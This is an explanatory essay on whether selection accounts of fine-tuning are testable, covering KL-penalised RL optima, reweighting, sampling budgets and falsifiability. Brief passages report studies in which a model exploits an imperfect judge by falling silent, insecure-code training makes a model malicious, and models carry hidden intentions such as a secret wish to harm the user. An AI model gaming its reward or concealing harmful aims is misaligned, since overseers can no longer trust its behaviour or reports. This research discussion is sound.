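# Tiny Base-Model Probabilities and Whether Selection Accounts of Fine-Tuning Can Be Tested

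## Why every text has some probability under a language model

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a document and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. To generate text, software draws one piece at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the step. To build a chatbot or a reasoning system, developers usually train a network on a very large body of documents and then fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is further training, on far less material, until the model follows instructions, writes working code or solves mathematics problems.

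Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning contributes. According to selection accounts, it gives a model nothing new and only raises the probability of outputs or kinds of behaviour that the model already had. If so, a thorough enough study of the base model (the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, p0 in formulas) would reveal everything the fine-tuned model can do. But a language model gives some probability to every text, including all correct and incorrect proofs. In that sense fine-tuning could never add anything, so a selection account must claim more than this to be worth debating.

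### From scores to probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, some tens of thousands of entries. At each position the network computes a real number, the score or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

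p(v | text so far) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the score of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is never zero. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) notes that softmax models therefore need no special correction for unlikely word sequences, unlike older models that counted phrases in a corpus. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) states in a formal remark that every token has a probability strictly between 0 and 1 at every position.

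The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule. For a prompt x and a continuation of T tokens,

p(y_1, …, y_T | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

The last token is a special one that marks the end of the text. A product of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so every finite text has a positive probability. The probabilities of all finite texts can still sum to less than 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) describes a small model whose end token always has a positive probability, but that probability shrinks so fast that the model has only about a 0.702 chance of ever stopping. If the end token's probability shrinks more slowly, as 1/(t+1) at step t, the text ends with probability 1. Real systems impose a maximum length, so only the finite texts they permit are guaranteed a positive probability.

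A text has zero probability if a developer masks one of its tokens, for example to force an answer into a fixed format. Masking sets the token's score to minus infinity, so the exponential of the score is exactly zero.

Truncated sampling is far more common. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes the standard methods. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero. For example, when a document begins with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives the next word "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 rules out every other continuation.

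The last exception is rounding, which occurs because computers store probabilities with finite precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token whose score is more than about 104 below the top score gets a probability that rounds to zero. In the 16-bit half-precision format, a gap of about 17 is enough. Programmers add the logarithms of token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because the product for even a moderately long text is too small to store.

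### What training does to small probabilities

In pretraining, the first phase, a model learns to predict the next token of existing documents. At each position its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a model that cannot tell exactly which continuations are impossible does better if it spreads a little probability over all of them. They idealise a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text, with a weight of perhaps 0.8 or more, and a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token that would never occur in real text could then still receive a probability of up to about 0.2/50,000, or four in a million.

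Some of the probability that a base model gives to a correct proof may be there only because the model gives every text some probability. A network with random weights also gives every proof a positive probability, though it has learned nothing and can't prove theorems. A model that chose uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give any particular 5,000-token proof a probability of about 10^-23,495.

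Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to demonstrations, which are pairs of a prompt and a desired response, and so raises the probability of those responses. As Li and Liu (2026) stress in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, the loss is the same whether people wrote the demonstrations, a search procedure found them, or a stronger model produced them. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's demonstrations is called distillation.

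In outcome-reward reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own attempts. For each prompt it samples several answers, a checker marks only the finished answer as right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that rewarded answers become more likely. Where the check is automatic, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Many versions add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the output distribution q away from the base model's, and so maximise

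E_q[R(x, y)] − β KL(q ‖ p0)

where R is the reward, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and a larger β holds the model closer to where it started. An attempt earns a reward only if the model happens to sample it. For outcome-reward RL, then, it matters a great deal how small a positive probability is.

### The probability of one text and the probability of success

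Surprisal measures how improbable a token is, usually in nats. A token with probability p has a surprisal of −ln p nats, so 1 nat corresponds to a probability of 1/e, or about 0.37. If the tokens of a 5,000-token proof have an average surprisal of 1 nat, the whole proof has probability e^-5000, or about 10^-2171. No practical amount of sampling would produce that exact text.

The model may still be able to prove the theorem, even if a particular proof has a probability of about e^-5000. Any particular sequence of 7,213 fair coin tosses has about the same probability, yet tossing a coin 7,213 times always produces one such sequence. The probability of a particular output generally shrinks exponentially with its length, so any long output is extremely improbable, even when it is typical of what the model writes.

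One nat per token is on the high side for current reasoning models. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured the token entropy of several models on five mathematics benchmarks. Token entropy is roughly the average negative log-probability of the next token, in nats. It was 0.44 nats for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, the starting point for further RL in their comparison. At that rate, a 1,000-token response has a probability of around 10^-191. The model answered 54.5% of the questions correctly, averaged over the five benchmarks.

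The quantity that bears on ability is the success probability, the total probability of all correct outputs for a prompt:

s(x) = Σ p̃(y | x), summed over every correct y

Wu and colleagues define it this way, with p̃ standing for the distribution of responses under stated decoding settings. These settings include any truncation and the temperature, a number that the sampler divides all scores by before the softmax to make the choice of token more or less random. The definition has to include these settings because they can change the sum. If a correct proof needs a token that top-p sampling cuts off, the proof adds nothing to the sum, even though the unmodified softmax gives it a positive probability.

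The success probability is the sum of the probabilities of all correct outputs, and it can be large even when each probability is tiny, because there are so many correct outputs. If a model's typical outputs each have a probability near e^-5000, there must be roughly e^5000 of them, and the success probability depends on what share of them is correct. If either of two wordings works at 500 places in a proof, that proof has 2^500 versions, or about 10^150. Length is also a poor guide to the success probability. If the model appends 100 tokens of closing pleasantries to each proof, at 1 nat per token, the probability of any one complete text falls by a factor of more than 10^43, but the success probability doesn't change.

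The softmax guarantees only that the success probability s is above zero, so s can still be tiny for a hard problem. At s = 10^-6, a correct answer turns up about once in a million samples. If s is 10^-100, no feasible amount of sampling is likely to produce one.

### Two forms of the selection account

One common form of the account concerns outputs. Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) state it for RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They conclude that the reasoning paths of RLVR-trained models "are already included in the base models' sampling distribution", and that the base model bounds what the trained models can do. They make an exception for distillation, which they think can introduce reasoning patterns the student model did not have.

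The exception is reasonable, but it cannot be justified by whether the outputs had any probability under the base model. The teacher's reasoning paths had a positive probability under the student before any training, as all texts do. If RLVR selects and distillation adds, the difference must be in how much probability the base model gave the outputs. Li and Liu accordingly call strict mathematical support, the set of all outputs with nonzero probability, "too weak for capability analysis".

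In the other form, fine-tuning shifts weight from some modes to others. Modes are components of the base model's behaviour, such as a competent or a careless persona, and the model's output distribution is a mixture of them. The best-known version is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, put forward in *The Persona Selection Model*, noting that the idea is older. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters, real and fictional, because it has to predict their writing. Marks and colleagues treat post-training, their term for the whole second phase, as an update on evidence. Training on a response y to an input x adds weight to hypotheses about the assistant's character that predicted y and removes it from those that predicted the opposite. The traits of the resulting distribution over characters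 largely determine how the finished assistant behaves.

Researchers who trained a model to use archaic names for birds found that it also answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, stating for instance that the United States has 38 states. The training data contained nothing about states, so the result looks arbitrary as a selection among outputs, but it makes sense if training raised the weight of a 19th-century writer. Measurements inside networks also support this explanation. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer those traits in the fully post-trained model.

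The mode form can also account for a large jump in ability. Suppose a competent mode has a weight of one in a thousand and solves a problem half the time, while the other modes never solve it. The base model succeeds once in 2,000 attempts on average, and a model with all its weight on the competent mode succeeds half the time.

### What could count against them?

No evidence could count against the output form of the selection account, taken literally. The base model gives a positive probability to any text a fine-tuned model writes, apart from exceptions due to masking and rounding. Looking at the whole distribution instead of single texts doesn't help, because almost any fine-tuned model's distribution can be produced by multiplying the base model's probability for each output by some positive factor and renormalising.

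The mode form looks easier to refute, since Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona would count against it. They add that such cases are often difficult to judge, as their own examples show. In one test, a user's message offered the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if it came up tails, and broke off just before the result. The model had to continue the user's text, not answer as the assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while across many variants of the test its pretrained predecessor typically gave the two outcomes about even chances. Marks and colleagues count this against the strictest view, that a post-trained model still only predicts text, but they suggest that most of that view could be saved if the assistant's traits may have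 carried over into everything the model generates.

New abilities are even harder to use as evidence. Marks and colleagues state that their account does not rule out such abilities. They describe post-training as teaching the model that the assistant knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, which no persona from pretraining can use. Described this way, almost any new skill could count as another fact about a selected character.

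A commenter on the forum version of the post raised a related objection, that most of the evidence would have fit equally well if it had come out the other way. Training a model to write insecure code makes it more malicious in unrelated conversations, and Marks and colleagues explain this by appealing to the kind of person who plants vulnerabilities. The commenter argued that if the model had stayed benign, they could have pointed out that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. The post's author replied that the training examples look egregious, not accidental, and that counting a null result as support would have been absurd. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to explain both ways, but still asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

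In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave a post-trained model a hidden instruction saying either that it loved owls or that it loved trains, then had it write sequences of numbers. The corresponding base model computed the probability of each sequence after a header describing an owl-loving assistant and after one describing a train-loving assistant. If post-training had built these traits from scratch, the base model should have done no better than chance (0.5 on Amram's measure). It scored 0.96 across 30 sequences. The post-trained model scored 0.61 when asked directly which instruction had produced the numbers.

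Other comparisons gave less clear results. In one, between number sequences from a model with a secret wish to harm the user and those from a model with a secret wish for friendship, the base model scored 0.52, which is chance. It is hard to say whether this counts against the persona model, because a defender can always reply that the header described the persona badly. The experiment also concerns only dispositions, so it does not show whether a base model gives appreciable weight to a mode that can solve problems the base model never solves, however often it is sampled.

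## Why almost any fine-tuned model is a reweighting of its base

The ideal end point of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a reweighting of the base model, in which each output's base probability is multiplied by a positive factor set by the reward, and the results are renormalised. Selection accounts often rely on this result. But for almost any fine-tuned model, the same algebra gives a reward that would have produced it, so the result supports a selection account only if something else restricts the reward.

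### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt x, and suppose that training could choose any distribution q over outputs, whether or not a network could represent it. The quantity to maximise is again the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

J(q) = E_q[r(x, y)] − β KL(q ‖ p0)

Written out, KL(q ‖ p0) is the average of log(q/p0) over outputs drawn from q. The solution is

q*(y | x) = p0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

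Here Z(x) is the sum of p0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(q*(y | x)/p0(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

When this expression replaces r in J(q), the terms in p0 cancel and leave

J(q) = β log Z(x) − β KL(q ‖ q*)

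The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So J is largest only when q equals q*. The proof assumes only that β is positive and that the rewards have an upper limit, which keeps Z finite.

The formula is easiest to read as a rule about odds. For two answers a and b to the same prompt,

log[q*(a)/q*(b)] = log[p0(a)/p0(b)] + (r(a) − r(b))/β

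As Li and Liu point out, a rare answer overtakes a common one once its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the log-odds against it under the base model. Suppose answer a is a million times rarer than answer b and has a reward 1 higher. The log-odds against a are 13.8, so a overtakes b when β falls below about 0.072. At β = 0.08, a is still about four times rarer than b, and at β = 0.06 it is 17 times more common. A small change in the training setting β can therefore produce what looks like a new ability, even though the reweighting factor has only become large enough to outweigh the base model's odds.

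### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) notes that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum q* is the posterior. In the paper's example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and q* is the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Training then amounts to variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

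They use this reading to explain why developers need a KL penalty. Without one, the best distribution puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, often a single text. That would be a bad language model even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best distribution is spread over many texts and keeps much of the base model's fluency and variety.

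The Bayesian reading appeals to people who think fine-tuning selects among behaviors the base model already has. Updating moves weight among hypotheses in the prior, and no evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability if it starts at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the corresponding point that a KL penalty rules out any response to which the base model gives zero probability. But a softmax model gives every permitted text a nonzero probability, so this restriction excludes almost nothing.

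The evidence also differs from evidence in ordinary statistics, where a likelihood is the probability of observed data under a hypothesis. Here developers choose the reward and the coefficient β, so they can double the strength of the evidence on a logarithmic scale by halving β, without observing anything new.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the substantive version of the idea as an open empirical question. Its "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of human preferences supplies the reward, produces a model that behaves like the pretrained distribution under some particular condition. Whether this is true may depend on whether training includes a KL penalty. For the hypothesis to go beyond the algebra, a "condition" has to be narrower than an arbitrary factor for each output. It might be a fact about the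 text's author that a prompt could have stated.

### From the fine-tuned model back to a reward

Now let q be any distribution that gives positive probability to the same outputs as p0. Pick any positive β and any constant C(x), and define

r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x)/p0(y | x)) + C(x)

Then p0 exp(r/β) equals q exp(C/β). Summing over all outputs gives Z = exp(C/β), and dividing by Z leaves q, so q is the optimum for this reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the optimum does not change when we add an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt, so C may differ from prompt to prompt.

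*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) states that any fine-tuned model is the solution to a KL-penalised reinforcement learning problem, however its developers trained it. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) restates this as a theorem and applies it to models that learned from demonstrations or from pairs of better and worse answers.

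The result holds even if neither model was trained from the other. Leaving aside masking and rounding, any two softmax models with the same vocabulary and length limit give positive probability to the same texts. A fine-tuned theorem prover and its base model are therefore reweightings of each other, and both are reweightings of a network with random weights. If the reward is chosen afterwards to fit the fine-tuned model, then calling that model a reweighting of its base does not rule out any outcome of fine-tuning.

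The formula also doesn't show which of its two factors, the base model's probabilities or the reward term, accounts for the fine-tuned model's capabilities. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the knowledge from pretraining to the base model's log-probabilities, and write that "capabilities gained from fine-tuning are captured in the reward". But someone who thinks fine-tuning adds no capabilities could cite the same equation.

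Mitchell and colleagues used the equation to combine models of different sizes. They took the log-ratio between a small fine-tuned model and its base model and added it, token by token, to the log-probabilities of a much larger base model. In one case they combined the ratio from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 pair with the 70-billion-parameter base. The equation doesn't guarantee that a ratio learned on one base model will improve another, so the method could have failed. Across three model families and two sets of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the method recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from the small fine-tuned model to the large one. This transfer between models, which the equation alone does not predict, is evidence that much of the larger chat models' factual advantage came from pretraining.

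### Demonstrations and a three-answer example

Supervised fine-tuning has no explicit reward, but it fits the same form. Minimising the average of −log p over demonstrations is equivalent, up to a constant, to minimising the divergence KL(p_demo ‖ p), where p_demo is the distribution of demonstrated responses. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training produces p_demo itself. Li and Liu show that the reward that would have led to the same result is β log(p_demo/p0), up to a constant. A response earns a positive reward if it is more common among the demonstrations than among the base model's outputs. They add that developers who fine-tune on demonstrations never compute such a reward.

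The two kinds of training can also be designed to share a target. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) describes a method that samples answers from the base model, weights each one by exp(r/β) and trains on the weighted answers as if they were demonstrations. This method has the same target, q*, as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Suppose a question has one correct answer, one common mistake and one rare mistake, and two developers fine-tune the same base model. One trains it on correct solutions, and the other uses a faulty answer key that lists the rare mistake as the solution.

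| Answer | Base model | First model | Factor | Second model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 89% | 89 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Common mistake | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.99% | 0.011 |
| Rare mistake | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 99% | 11 |

With β = 1, each model is an exact optimum if the rewards are the logarithms of its factors. These rewards are about 4.5, −2.2 and −2.2 for the first model, and −4.6, −4.5 and 2.4 for the second. The formula fits both models exactly, even though the first has almost mastered the question and the second has almost lost the ability to answer it. Nobody could have predicted which would happen from knowing only that fine-tuning reweights the base model.

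If the reward is instead fixed before training at 1 for the correct answer and 0 for either mistake, it produces the first model when β is about 0.15. It can't produce the second model at any β, because it never lowers the probability of the correct answer or changes the ten-to-one ratio between the two mistakes.

### What a reward fixed in advance excludes

The same calculation works for any number of outputs. Let c be the base model's success probability on a prompt. With a reward of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for the rest,

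Z = 1 − c + c e^(1/β)

Every correct output is multiplied by the same factor, e^(1/β)/Z, and every incorrect output by 1/Z. The new success probability is therefore

c e^(1/β) / (1 − c + c e^(1/β))

Put differently, the odds of success rise by a factor of e^(1/β).

For β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A success probability of 10^-6 rises to about 2%, while one of 10^-12 rises only to about 2 × 10^-8. For β = 0.01, the factor is about 3 × 10^43, and even a success probability of 10^-30 rises to nearly 1.

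This sensitivity comes from a trade-off between reward and penalty. A model that answers correctly every time gains almost 1 in reward if c is tiny. Dymetman shows that such a model must diverge from the base model by at least −ln c nats. At c = 10^-6 that minimum is 13.8 nats, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is 1.38, which is more than the reward gained. At c = 10^-30 the minimum is 69 nats, but the penalty at β = 0.01 is only 0.69, which is less than the reward gained. Dymetman also notes that the same β has different effects on different base models. To reach 90% success, β has to be about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

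This account makes predictions, unlike the bare claim of reweighting. It predicts that training leaves the relative odds of any two correct outputs unchanged, so if the base model produces a correct algebraic proof three times as often as a correct geometric one, the trained model will too. Wu and colleagues also derive a prediction about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k cannot fall for any k, because the success probability cannot fall on any prompt.

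Under this account, outputs can become more or less varied, though people often associate selection with narrowing. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a base model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and a correct one with probability 0.1. If the odds of the correct answer rise ninefold, the two answers become equally likely and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. Starting from an even split, the same ninefold increase lowers the entropy to 0.325 nats.

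Real training doesn't match the pass@k prediction, at least on test questions. Wu and colleagues compared an RLVR-trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, with the model it was trained from, sampling up to thousands of answers per question from each. The trained model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. A few of those losses may be due to sampling chance. The formula also applies strictly only to prompts on which the model received rewards, and a benchmark may contain few of these. But with so many losses, the trained model can't be described as the original with every correct answer's probability multiplied by the same factor.

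### Why the optimum is only a target

As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model's distribution restricted to correct outputs. This distribution can be sampled without training by drawing answers from the base model until one is correct and keeping only that one. This takes 1/c draws on average, or 10^30 when c is 10^-30. The formula gives the resulting distribution but not the number of draws needed, which a later section discusses.

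The optimum depends very little on what the base model has learned. A model that picks tokens uniformly at random writes a given 5,000-token proof with a probability of about 10^-23,495. With β = 10^-5, the factor e^(1/β) is about 10^43,429, so the ideal result of training this model with a 0/1 reward is a nearly perfect prover of that theorem. No one would expect an actual training run to get there, because it would never sample a correct proof to reward.

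Korbak and colleagues distinguish defining a target distribution from approximating it, and stress that either step can go wrong on its own. Fan likewise warns that practical algorithms may not reach the closed-form optimum.

The most common algorithm for outcome-reward RL is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If all the answers fail, every reward equals the average, and the group gives the network no information about what a correct answer looks like. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes DeepSeek's reasoning models, reports groups of 16 for one 32-billion-parameter model. If the success probability on a problem is 10^-6, only about one in 62,500 groups of that size contains a correct answer.

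Some training runs exclude rare answers altogether. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports training search agents on five answers per question, drawn with top-p sampling at p = 0.95. A correct answer that needs a token outside the top 95% of probability can never be drawn. The larger models trained for 205 steps with a learning rate of 5 × 10^-7. Training this short may stop far from any optimum, in which case the number of steps limits the change more than the penalty does.

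### Small, moving and missing penalties

If training reached the optimum, the KL coefficients that developers use would make even extremely improbable successes common. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives β = 0.04 as an example of a common value, and at that value the optimum would turn a success probability of about 10^-11 into an even chance. DeepSeek used 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model, which would do the same for a probability of about 10^-434. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports a run with a plain 0/1 reward and a coefficient of 0.0001, which would do the same for about 10^-4343. Under penalties this weak, the optimum answers nearly every training problem correctly, including many that the base model would not solve in any feasible number of samples. So the KL term cannot be what keeps a model trained this way within its base model's practical reach.

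These figures are rough because GRPO usually rescales rewards. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the standard version, which divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With one success in a group of 16, the gap between a correct and an incorrect answer becomes about 4 instead of 1, which has the same effect as dividing β by 4. In the small models of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, a run with both the rescaling and a very strong penalty of β = 1 needed about as many successful groups of samples as a run with neither, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

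The reference model in the formula may also change during training. In DeepSeek's run, the latest version of the model replaced the reference every 400 steps. If each stage reached its optimum, the factors would multiply, and n stages at one value of β would produce the same model as a single stage at β/n. The controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* penalize divergence from the model that generated the current batch of answers, so nothing ties the result to the original base model.

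Other developers leave the penalty out. *DeepTool* (2026) and *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* both list a coefficient of zero. The second paper cites an argument from DAPO, an earlier training method, that models learning to reason at length move far from their starting point anyway, so they don't need to be tied to the frozen original. The evidence on whether leaving the penalty out is safe is mixed. Removing it caused catastrophic failure in *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, but adding it did not prevent training from collapsing in the search-agent experiments.

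Without a penalty, the formula no longer determines a single distribution. Dymetman points out that every distribution confined to correct outputs then achieves the same maximum reward, whether it keeps the base model's variety or always produces the same solution. The distribution that training approaches depends on the algorithm and the network.

Even a penalty that keeps the divergence small can allow strange behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) reports an experiment in which a language model played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward from an imperfect automatic judge. With only 10 or 20 nats of divergence allowed for a whole episode, the model exploited the judge by settling into mutual silence with the student, which added little further divergence. Under the formula, 20 nats are enough to condition on an event with a base probability of 2 × 10^-9. The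 paper also reports trouble with a constant penalty per token. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to do so kept the model from learning at all.

### Clipping and limits of the network

Many algorithms also clip their updates. *DeepTool* explains that they take the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled the answer, and bound it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A typical ε is 0.2, so the algorithm does not reward raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one round. A token with a probability of 10^-6 would then need 72 successful rounds to reach one half, and it would have to appear in the samples each time. The penalised objective has no such limit. Clipping limits each update but not the total distance from the base model, so it mostly slows down the rarest tokens.

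The network may also be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman demonstrates this with the 27 possible three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. The nine sequences whose first and last tokens match count as correct. The trained model chooses its last token based only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first token directly. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, while the filtered model would have given about 49% to the other six correct sequences. With β = 0.1, the trained model put 97% on just one of those three. Even when Dymetman made the trained model flexible enough to represent the filtered model exactly, gradient ascent from the base model collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the result depended on the path that training took.

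This toy example shows how training can change the relative odds of correct outputs even though the ideal formula preserves them. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) proposes a measure of such changes in real models. It groups valid correct solutions into distinct types and computes an effective number of types, the exponential of their entropy. If three types are equally common, the number is 3, and it falls towards 1 as one type becomes dominant. The ideal 0/1 reweighting would leave this number unchanged, so a fall shows that training did something other than that reweighting.

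### One network for all prompts

The formula treats each prompt separately, as if training could set the answers to one question without affecting any other, but a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) notes that a model's scores are continuous functions of its input, so extreme scores learned on training prompts carry over to nearby inputs. This can make a model overconfident on questions it was not trained on. It may also explain how RLVR can make a model fail questions it could previously solve.

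Training on other prompts can also help. Consider a hard problem on which the base model's success probability is 10^-12. With β = 0.1, the optimum for that prompt alone is about 2 × 10^-8, and training would almost certainly never sample a correct answer. But training on easier problems that use the same steps may change the parameters in ways that raise success on the hard one too, to 1% or even 50%. If the hard problem is not in the training set, no penalty applies to it. The final model would still be a reweighting of the base model on that prompt, with an enormous factor on the correct answers, but that factor would not have come from rewarding correct answers to that problem.

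## What would make the selection account testable

A selection account fits every outcome of training if we can choose the reweighting factors after seeing the fine-tuned model. It makes testable predictions only if we add a restriction, for example on how rare the selected outputs can be, how far training can move the distribution, or what training selects among. A restriction that rules out more outcomes makes the account more informative about fine-tuning and easier to refute.

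### Falsifiability and repairs

In *Science as Falsification*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1963) argued that a theory counts as scientific only if some conceivable observation could refute it. Admirers of a refuted theory can always save it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting its terms, but Popper thought that this destroys, or at least lowers, the theory's scientific status. Someone makes this kind of rescue if they respond to every new ability by saying that the base model must have had it at some lower, unmeasured probability, which is almost always true of a softmax model.

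Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos found the criterion too strict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics for decades although Mercury's orbit did not fit it, and Lakatos thought they were right to. He described a research programme as a hard core of claims that its supporters protect, surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when a prediction fails. Newton's laws, for example, yield predictions about the night sky only when combined with assumptions about the masses and positions of the planets. Lakatos approved of adjustments that lead to new predictions, at least some of which turn out to be true. A programme degenerates if its adjustments only cover known problems, though he allowed supporters to stay with it for a while in case it recovered.

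The hard core of the selection account is the claim that fine-tuning only raises the probability of what the base model already had. Like Newton's laws, this claim predicts no particular experimental result without auxiliary hypotheses. An experiment can refute the combination, and a defender may then reasonably try different auxiliary hypotheses. But if defenders respond to failures only by loosening those hypotheses, the account is degenerating.

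### A sampling budget

The most natural restriction is on how many samples it takes to find an output. Li and Liu call the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce its accessible support. "Practically" means within finite budgets for sampling, decoding, search, optimisation and divergence from the base model. If fine-tuning makes accessible behaviours more reliable, they call it capability elicitation. If it brings other behaviours within reach, they call it capability creation. They distinguish four regimes:

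- In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already produces the behaviour reliably and the training examples show it clearly. Training a model to follow a format is often like this.
- In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare in single attempts but turns up among many samples. Training can then raise a benchmark score a great deal without bringing anything new within reach.
- In barrier-crossing discovery, success depends on a run of improbable intermediate steps, as in long reasoning or the use of several tools in sequence. Sampling whole answers doesn't reliably get there, so training needs help from search, rewards for single steps, or tools.
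- In the unsupported regime, the base model gives the behaviour zero probability. Reinforcement learning then has no successful attempts to reward.

Wu and colleagues call a question accessible if the model's success probability on it is above a chosen threshold ε. A model with success probability s produces at least one correct answer in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is 1/n, all n samples still fail about 37% of the time. If all n samples fail, we can be 95% confident that s is below roughly 3/n, which is 0.00037 for 8,192 samples. Showing with the same confidence that s is below one in a million takes about three million samples on a single question, all of them failures.

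If ε is fixed in advance, evidence can count against the selection account. Suppose a defender sets ε at 0.001 and claims that training makes a question reliably solvable only if the base model's success probability was above that. If the base model then fails a question on all 8,192 attempts and the fine-tuned model solves it nine times out of ten, that is strong evidence against the claim, because a base model with a success probability of 0.001 would have only about a 1 in 3,600 chance of failing every attempt.

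Li and Liu's discussion also suggests a test that does not depend on a threshold. They argue that the fair comparison for reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning on samples selected by a checker or search procedure, rather than on ordinary demonstrations. If reinforcement learning only selects from the base model's tail, fine-tuning on the base model's own accepted answers should produce most of the same gain.

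One objection to setting any budget is that the same gain can count as selection under one budget and creation under another. On a dice task in Wu and colleagues' data, the base model solved 48% of the questions within 1,024 attempts and all of them within 8,192. Reliable success on the other 52% would therefore count as creation under the smaller budget and selection under the larger one. Li and Liu accept this, saying that their regions depend on the base model, the decoding method, the evaluation and the available computing power.

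This does little harm if researchers set the budget before the experiment. "The base model will solve these questions within 8,192 attempts" is a good prediction, whatever one calls the gain. Choosing the budget afterwards does harm because a defender of the selection account can always double the number of attempts.

A less arbitrary budget is the number of answers drawn during training. If a run draws 16 answers to a problem on each of 100 passes, it draws 1,600 in all. If the success probability stayed at 10^-6, the chance that any of them was correct would be about one in 600. If the model still learns to solve the problem, rewarded successes on that problem probably did not start the improvement, though training on other problems may have. This budget therefore helps distinguish two possible causes of the improvement, rather than only deciding what to call it.

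Faulty checking is a more practical difficulty. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then had human experts re-examine the accepted answers. The checker had wrongly accepted 28% of the answers that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. The rarer a base model's successes are, the more of them may be lucky guesses or answers reached by faulty reasoning. If the answers are whole numbers below 1,000, blind guessing succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so a threshold of 0.001 tests almost nothing on those questions.

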